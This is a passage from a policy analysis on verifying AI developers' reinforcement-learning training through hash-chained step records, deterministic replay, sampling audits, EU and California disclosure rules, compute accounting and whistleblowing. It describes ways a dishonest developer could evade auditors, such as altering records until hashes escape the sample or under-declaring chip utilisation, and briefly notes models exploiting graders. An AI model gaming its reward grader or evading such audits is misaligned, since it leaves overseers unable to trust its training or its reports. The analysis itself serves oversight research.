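### A record for one training step

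Developers already have practical reasons to save most of what a Verifier would need. *What Broke & Why* recommends writing every rollout to a file, including the model's text, its tool calls, the responses and each component of the reward, mainly so that developers can see when a model is exploiting its grader. But a developer can edit such a log at any time.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) sets out a useful order of events for checking an outside company's fine-tuning. The two sides commit to the specification, the company trains and commits to each step, and then it seals the record. Only after that does a public source of randomness determine which steps the auditor reruns. (The version that the researchers tested used local randomness instead.)

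The record below extends this idea to reinforcement learning. It is a proposed combination of methods from several systems, and it remains untested as a whole. Before step $t$, the Prover sends the Verifier an opening hash:

$$a_t = H(R_{t-1}, w_t, e, g, q)$$

$R_{t-1}$ is the finished record of the previous step, and $w_t$ is a hash of the current weights and optimizer state. The hash $e$ covers the environment image and its tools, $g$ covers the grader, and $q$ covers the task pool, the rule for choosing tasks, and the training code.

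The Verifier replies with an unpredictable number $v_t$. Together with the declared rule, this number determines which tasks come up and the seed for each attempt. The Prover then generates the rollouts, grades them, updates the model and sends a closing hash:

$$R_t = H(a_t, v_t, D_t, w_{t+1})$$

$D_t$ is a hash of everything that happened during the step, including each token, tool response, loss mask, reward and discarded attempt. The seeds number the attempts, so the Verifier can tell if one is missing. $w_{t+1}$ is a hash of the weights and optimizer state after the update.

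Suppose the Prover later changes one reward in step 500 from 0 to 1. This changes $D_{500}$ and therefore $R_{500}$. Because $R_{500}$ is part of the opening hash for step 501, every later record changes as well. None of them would match the hashes the Verifier received during training.

The Verifier can recompute some entries from the saved files. Others are only *witnessed*, meaning the evidence for them comes from whoever observed them at the time.

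| Entry | Recomputed or witnessed? | How the Verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and optimizer state before the step | Recomputed | Match them to the end of the previous step |
| Environment image, grader and training code | Recomputed | Hash the files, then inspect and run them |
| Choice of tasks and seeds | Recomputed | Apply the declared rule to $v_t$ |
| Tokens the model wrote | Recomputed | Rerun the checkpoint with the seed |
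| Responses from an offline page store or a sealed program | Recomputed | Repeat the calls |
| Live web pages, users' messages and laboratory readings | Witnessed | Rely on an outside observer or a signature |
| Rewards from a program or a saved model | Recomputed | Grade the rollout again |
| Rewards from people or a retired judge model | Witnessed | Rely on an outside observer or a signature |
| Weights and optimizer state after the step | Recomputed | Rerun the update |
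| Time at which the Prover made each commitment | Witnessed | Use the Verifier's own log of arrivals |

Hashing the record adds very little if the Prover, the party being checked, is the only one who observed the experience being generated. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built a linked record for small agents that learned to balance a pole and swing a jointed arm. A program then replayed the recorded actions exactly. Liu warns that such a replay verifies the record but can't establish that the recorder was honest.

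Proof that a website served a page does not show that the page's contents are true, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

In Liu and Sharma's system, the witness is a small, deliberately obscured program on the trainer's own machines that measures the rest of the software and signs the chain. They assume that the trainer can't copy or alter this program undetected. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but a large developer with a strong motive to cheat could put far more effort into breaking the program. A more ambitious option is a separate processor that records training from inside a tamper-proof enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes this option as still needing research and development.

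Sending the hashes to the Verifier during the run avoids the need for a trusted program on the Prover's machines, at least for showing when each record existed. At 32 bytes per hash, 25,000 steps would need less than two megabytes.

### Storing a trillion tokens

TOPLOC stores a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, so fingerprints for a trillion rollout tokens would take up 8.1 terabytes. The tokens themselves would take up about 4 terabytes, at four bytes each.

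The number of checkpoints depends on how many tokens go into each step. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 rollouts per step. If each rollout averages 10,000 tokens, a step has about 41 million tokens, so a trillion tokens take about 24,400 steps.

| What the Prover stores | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| All rollout tokens | 4 TB |
| TOPLOC fingerprints for those tokens | 8.1 TB |
| The weights after every step | 1,500 TB |
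| Weights and optimizer state after every step | 9,400 TB |
| Weights and optimizer state after every 100th step | 94 TB |

The last two rows assume 12 bytes per weight, which is common for this kind of training. Saving only the weights after every step would take nearly 190 times as much space as the fingerprints. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, at two bytes per weight, those saved weights would fill about 51,000 terabytes.

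At the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for a two-terabyte drive, the tokens and fingerprints would cost about $540 to store and INTELLECT-2's weights about $68,000, before backups. Storage is therefore no obstacle to saving rollouts. Checkpoints are a more serious expense for the largest models, though *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* suggests a way to reduce it. Many weights stay the same from one step to the next, so a Prover could store only the changes. The fingerprints the paper describes also take less space than TOPLOC's, at four bytes per token.

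If training is exactly reproducible, the Prover can delete most checkpoints. The Verifier can start from the nearest earlier checkpoint and use the stored rollouts to rerun the updates up to the step it wants to check. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, this would take about 50 updates on average. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five checkpoints, so a custody regime would need a separate archive.

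### How many steps to check

The arithmetic for rerunning steps at random is much the same as for the segments in the BSI's scheme. If a fraction $q$ of the steps contain a violation, $n$ reruns find at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^n$.

If 5% of steps contain violations, rerunning 59 randomly chosen steps gives a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, and rerunning 90 gives a 99% chance, even in a very long run.

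If violations occur in 0.01% of steps, the formula gives 29,956 reruns for a 95% chance of catching one, which is more steps than many runs have. In a run of 10,000 steps, 0.01% is a single step. The Verifier would have to rerun 9,500 steps to have a 95% chance of including it, so sampling would save little work compared with rerunning them all.

Rerunning randomly chosen segments would probably miss a splice between two training runs, because only the segment at the join is false. Baker and colleagues instead recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment.

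Sampling works much better for individual rollouts. The trillion-token run has about 100 million of them. Suppose 300 are false, meaning the model didn't generate them with the assigned seeds. If the Verifier checks a random 1% of all rollouts, it has a 95% chance of including at least one false one, even if the Prover put them all in the same step. Checking this sample with prefill would take only 0.2–0.3% of the compute used to generate all the rollouts.

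For the biology rule, the best plan is probably to rerun every update but check only a sample of the rollouts. Rerunning the updates would expose a hidden batch of documents in any step, and would take about as much compute as the original updates. Checking the sample would then catch a Prover who had fabricated rollouts to explain the change in weights, unless only a handful of fakes were needed.

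The Verifier must choose its sample after the Prover has committed to the data. Baker and colleagues point out that if a record's hash determines whether an auditor will check it, a Prover can make tiny changes to the record until its hash falls outside the sample.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model does billions of additions for every token, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks. All the text after that word may then be different.

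Inference software makes this worse by processing many requests together in a batch. It groups the additions in whatever way is fast for that batch size, so a model's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times, even though it always chose the most probable token.

In some models, only a few specialised parts process each token, and the software may send a token elsewhere if the preferred part is busy with other requests. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning the whole batch in such cases, so the record must include which requests were in that batch.

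Asynchronous training complicates record-keeping. INTELLECT-2's contributors generated rollouts with weights that were two or more steps old, because sending each new checkpoint to them took about 14 minutes. The update each rollout went into depended partly on when it arrived. The Verifier can reproduce this only if the record includes the order of arrival and the checkpoint that generated each part of each rollout.

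Developers also tend to generate rollouts with one program and train on them with another, and the two programs can calculate different probabilities for the same text even with the same weights. Jaghouar and colleagues found the probabilities from their generation software too unstable to use, so they recalculated them on the training cluster. A Verifier needs to know which set the developer used for the update.

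Graders can have similar problems. A program that hits a time limit on a busy machine may finish on an idle one, which changes the reward from 0 to 1. A replayable environment therefore needs to limit operations instead of running time, and to use a simulated clock.

### The falling cost of exact replay

In September 2025 Thinking Machines released GPU programs that group additions in the same way whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a Qwen model with 8 billion weights then gave identical results in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a widely used inference program, reduced the loss to about 34%. They also worked with another project to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

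Later systems make results reproducible in different ways. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) fixes the order of additions even when the number of GPUs changes, so that generation and training give identical probabilities. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, then checks it in a fixed order and goes back when a token doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a standard shape so that ordinary GPU programs give consistent results.

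In *Detent*, published in November, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe what may be the lowest-overhead option so far for whole rollouts. They noticed that many fast GPU programs already give consistent results, and that the inconsistency comes from switching between them as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that control this switching and fixes them before the run. It took 4–17% longer per token than ordinary software, whereas the built-in deterministic modes of two common programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

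Xin and colleagues also tested Detent on rollouts with fixed seeds, using three models with up to 70 billion weights. All 512 rollouts from each model replayed exactly, even alongside different requests. The probabilities also matched exactly when the software processed the finished text in one pass, so a Verifier could use this prefill method, which takes less compute, and still require an exact match. Throughput was 8–16% lower than with ordinary software.

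Developers may adopt exact replay for their own benefit. With ordinary software, the training program exactly reproduced the generation program's probabilities for only 1.0–47.7% of tokens. In a test designed to expose this mismatch, a model with 1.5 billion weights collapsed during ordinary reinforcement learning, and its score on a maths competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, training remained stable but took 18% longer per token. The test used one small model and a recipe already known to fail, but it suggests that a record built for outsiders could also improve training.

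Exact replay with Detent requires the same type and number of GPUs, the same software version and the same fixed values. The record should therefore include all of these, and the Verifier needs matching hardware. Some 8-bit number formats don't work because they scale each request's numbers based on the whole batch.

Updates, like rollouts, need to be reproducible. According to Baker and colleagues, Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, so reproducible updates are possible at large scale, at least on Google's own chips.

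Long agent rollouts are a harder test. Xin and colleagues measured throughput on rollouts of 1,024 tokens and say they plan to target agent training next. A coding agent's rollout can be hundreds of times longer, and one early mismatch could change everything after it.

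## What do disclosure laws and verification proposals do about these signals?

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish a description of their training data. Neither law requires them to hand over the rollouts, checkpoints or commitments that a Verifier would need to test that description.

The EU's disclosure duty comes from Article 53 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. For a language model, the European Commission's rough test is whether training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must complete and publish the form in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so a provider couldn't complete it from a pretraining log alone.

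AI feedback is covered most clearly, in the section on synthetic data. That section applies to training "directly on the outputs of another AI model" and gives distillation and AI feedback through reinforcement learning as examples. The provider must name the other model if it is on the market, or describe it if it isn't. In a final section for "other sources", the provider gives a narrative description of any remaining sources, including labels from paid raters and human-generated data used in reinforcement learning.

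Neither section fits a coding model that learns from its own attempts and a test suite, because no other AI model wrote the attempts and no person graded them. The provider could describe its environments under "other sources", or under private datasets if it bought them, but the form has no field for environments, rollouts or graders.

For user data, providers state on the form whether they trained on people's interactions with their models or other products, and which products collected the data. A developer that trained on thumbs-up ratings would tick a box and name the product. It would not have to disclose how much weight it gave those ratings.

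Web pages that a model reads during training are harder to classify. The Commission leaves out material that a model retrieves while operating, "unless the model actively learns from this input data". It's unclear how this applies to masked pages, since the model trains on its own words about a page but not on the page itself. If these pages count as scraped data, a large provider only has to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. For a store like LiteResearcher's, with over a million domains, the list would have about 100,000 entries and would probably omit a small virology site.

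The form also asks for the amount of text, in three ranges: under a billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Providers may leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate. A developer with 12 trillion tokens of documents could therefore add a trillion tokens of rollouts and tick the same box.

None of this would help much with the biology rule. The European Commission states that its AI Office, which enforces these duties, will not check whether a provider used specific content. The Office can request confidential technical documentation, which includes details of the training process and data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. That documentation seems a better place to ask about environments than the public form, though some open-source models are exempt from providing it.

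### Who has to describe a modified model?

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if it changes the model enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest setting the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

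In the hypothetical example from the discussion of inherited weights, Alder's training took about 4.2 × 10^23 operations, so a modifier would have to use more than 1.4 × 10^23 to cross the threshold. Birch used at most 6.9 × 10^21, or 1.6% of Alder's compute, and Cedar used 0.5%. Neither would have to publish a summary, even though Birch's deleted data is the only gap in the model's lineage.

Four companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute. None would cross the threshold, but together they would have used more compute than the first developer did.

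The Commission reasons that a modification above the compute threshold will probably change the model significantly, and concedes that few modifications may currently be that large. The threshold is a sensible way to limit paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for a rule about specific knowledge. For example, the retraining attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used far less compute than the threshold.

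A modifier that crosses the threshold has to report only the data it used for the modification. It must also name the base model, if that model is on the EU market, and link to its summary if there is one. The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the original provider's later fine-tuning is part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider's summary should therefore cover any reinforcement learning it does.

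Providers that keep training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if new data requires a significant change. A developer that released a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can, could release almost 900 between updates.

### California's law

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) covers more modifiers. It applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a generative AI system for public use, including by fine-tuning that materially changes its performance, and it sets no compute threshold. Cedar would probably have to publish a description in California even though it didn't have to in the EU.

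However, the duty covers data "used by the developer", so Cedar could presumably describe its own 50 billion tokens and leave out Alder's and Birch's.

Developers must also state whether they use synthetic data generation, which the act defines as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition fits a model rewriting textbook pages fairly well but not a model trying to fix a bug, because nobody intends the attempt to resemble any existing dataset. For labelled data, developers must describe the types of labels, which would probably include preference labels but not the raters' reasons or the information the reward model already contained.

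| Signal | EU template | EU guidelines on compute and modified models | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Name or describe any other AI model whose outputs the provider trained on | Generating it counts towards a model's compute for the strictest duties, unless the data are public | State whether development used synthetic data made from "seed data" |
| User data | State whether training used it, and which products collected it | A modifier above the threshold reports its own | State whether datasets contain personal or aggregate consumer information |
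| Reinforcement learning | Report AI feedback and human-generated data; no field for environments or program graders | Training a reward model does not count towards compute | Not named |
| Inherited models | Name a base model that is on the EU market, and link to any summary | A modifier reports only its own data, and only above one third of the original compute | Modifiers describe the data they used; no separate rule for the base model's data |

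### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

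The EU amended the AI Act this year, but the changes described in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) concern other matters. They postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems and ban systems that generate sexual content without the subject's consent. In May, the European Commission was still offering the July 2025 version of the template.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four published summaries in January, before enforcement began, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The paper also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, in which the answer to a question about public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

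Blankvoort and colleagues graded each document on 242 points. Apertus scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. On synthetic data, the transparency scores ranged from 9% for Phi-4 to 100% for three other models. These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, so a complete and plausible but false summary could still get a high grade.

Two of the four summaries had a gap in the model's lineage. The summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 gave no details of the earlier model that SmolLM3 came from, and the assessors weren't sure whether the law required any. The Polish model Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and Mistral had published no summary to link to. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some of these gaps may close.

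On 18 November, xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse a judge's refusal to temporarily block California's law, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The act contains no audit procedure and no penalty.

Better compliance would not fix the main limitation, which is that disclosure can leave the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset hidden. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that disclosure won't produce accountability while these stay hidden. This applies even more to environments, where the choice of grader can matter more than any file.

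### Does the declared work explain the chips?

Researchers who design checks for international agreements start with the hardware, because a government that expects cheating has little reason to trust the other side's own reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes *compute accounting*. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a Verifier tests the register by rerunning some of the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

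Scher and Thiergart wanted to detect large training runs. They focused on pretraining and noted that agreements might later have to cover post-training too. That focus was reasonable in 2024, before post-training became the source of so much new capability. Baker and colleagues, who do discuss data made during training, aim more broadly to identify the models, data and code behind any large-scale use of chips, so that a Verifier can test them.

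Compute accounting is hard to use for a rule about small amounts of data, because a small unexplained percentage can still be a large amount of compute. Suppose a developer used 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the register accounts for 99% of them. The remaining 1% is 10^23 operations, which is the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

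Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the unexplained remainder would be enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 238 billion hidden tokens, far more than a typical fine-tuning run uses. Retraining the same model on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, would take about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, and the remainder would be enough to do this nearly 800 times. To rule out even one such attack, the register would have to account for all but about one part in 80,000 of the compute.

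Reinforcement learning makes the remainder harder to measure. A Verifier can count chips and hours, but it also has to know how hard the chips were working:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed and $U$ the share of that speed the chips achieved. Epoch AI assumed $U$ was 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days would perform 1.3 × 10^24 operations at 5% and 5.2 × 10^24 at 20%. A Prover that declared 5% but secretly achieved 20% could hide the difference, which is 39 times the general-purpose threshold.

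Rerunning part of the declared work on the same kind of chip would show how long it should take, and power meters could reveal chips that were busier than declared. Baker and colleagues list this kind of check as an open research problem. A Verifier would need to estimate the best efficiency a job could reach and its expected power use. For a long agent rollout, the Verifier would also need to work out how much of the waiting time was genuine.

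To decide whether a model reaches 10^25 operations of training compute, the Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, and the compute behind any inherited weights. It does not count the training of reward models or of the teachers used in distillation, and it accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. These rules are meant for sorting models into categories, and a custody regime would need its own.

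Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text, so it could answer users' questions but not join a large training run. This would do little to enforce the biology rule, because 128 H100s at 35% of peak speed could finish the 300-million-token retraining in less than an hour without any outside connection. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between answering questions and training, since generating rollouts looks like answering questions and the results leave as text. However, the group would still need regular copies of the new weights, and a strict limit would slow those down.

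Even perfect accounting would show only that the declared work used all the compute, not that the declared environments were harmless.

### What staff can report

People who worked on a model may know things that were never logged. A contractor knows where the idea for a task came from, and a rater may remember why raters kept preferring certain answers. An inspector could interview several of these people separately about who wrote a grader, why the team changed it and which tasks the team dropped, then compare their answers with each other and with the training transcript.

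Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and point out that both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are less sure. They agree these methods are simple and available now, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

A rough calculation shows why the number of people matters. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

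$$1 - 0.95^n$$

For 50 people that is 92%, and for three people it is 14%. A secret frontier-scale run would probably need dozens of staff, but adding a few hundred documents to a training run might need only one or two, so whistleblowing, like compute accounting, is weakest at detecting such additions.

People also have to recognise a violation. A supplier's employee who writes a biology task may not know which model will train on it or what the rules prohibit. Cursor already has an AI agent build some of its tasks, and as more developers do this, there will be fewer people to ask.

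According to 高, the AI Office opened a confidential whistleblower channel in August for people who work with AI providers. A custody regime would need a similar channel that covers environment suppliers and their contractors, who may know more about a task than anyone at the lab. It would also need to protect them, because a contractor who depends on one or two large customers has a lot to lose by reporting a problem.

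### Restricting the channels

A regulator could also reduce what needs checking by allowing developers to train only in approved environments, without the live web, and only from base models with an accepted lineage. A Verifier could then inspect and replay files for many entries that it would otherwise have to accept on a witness's word.

Violations of simple prohibitions are also easier for people to report. An engineer can see that a training cluster has an internet connection, or that a run began from an unlisted checkpoint, but would have little chance of noticing 300 prohibited articles among billions of documents. I think this is the best argument for restricting channels, because it makes staff reports useful even when only a few people are involved.

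Banning the live web looks like the easiest of the three restrictions. OpenAI has already stopped using it to train its frontier models, and LiteResearcher's results suggest that a model can learn to search just as well from a large stored copy. Developers would mainly have to build and filter the copy, and several could share one. The ban would need exceptions or separate rules for users' messages and laboratory instruments, which also bring in outside information.

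Approving environments would be slower and more expensive. If a specialist needed two hours per task at $100 an hour (an illustrative figure), approval would add $200 per task, doubling the price of the cheapest ones. Approving 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million, which is small next to a frontier developer's compute budget but large for a startup. Buyers of the same environment could split the cost.

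Delay may do more harm than the fees. Cursor changed rewards and tasks mid-run. If each change needed a week's review, the chips would sit idle or train on a reward that the team knew was faulty. Regulators could approve the program that generates tasks instead of each task, as the *RLVE* design would allow, and let developers make certain kinds of changes without prior approval. But a dishonest Prover could exploit every such exception.

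Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because developers build some environments themselves to hide their training priorities, and an approval body would see all of those environments. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest technology that checks data without revealing it, and rules that require several parties to agree before anyone takes enforcement action. An agency that approved every environment would need both safeguards, since it would help decide what every advanced model could practise.

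The lineage requirement would burden small developers most and barely affect large companies that already train from scratch. If no existing base model qualified, Cedar would have to train its own. At 35% of peak speed and an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, repeating Alder's training would cost about $670,000, compared with about $3,300 for Cedar's own 50 billion tokens.

Joe Mullin made a similar point about California's AB 412, which would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they train on. He argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that much of this information doesn't exist and that the requirement would entrench the largest companies. The first objection is weaker against a custody rule that applies only to future training, because developers can start saving records before they begin. The second still holds unless small developers can build on a base model that already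 meets the rule. Governments could pay for a few open models with full transcripts of training from the initial random weights, so that a company like Cedar could comply for little more than the price of its own fine-tuning.
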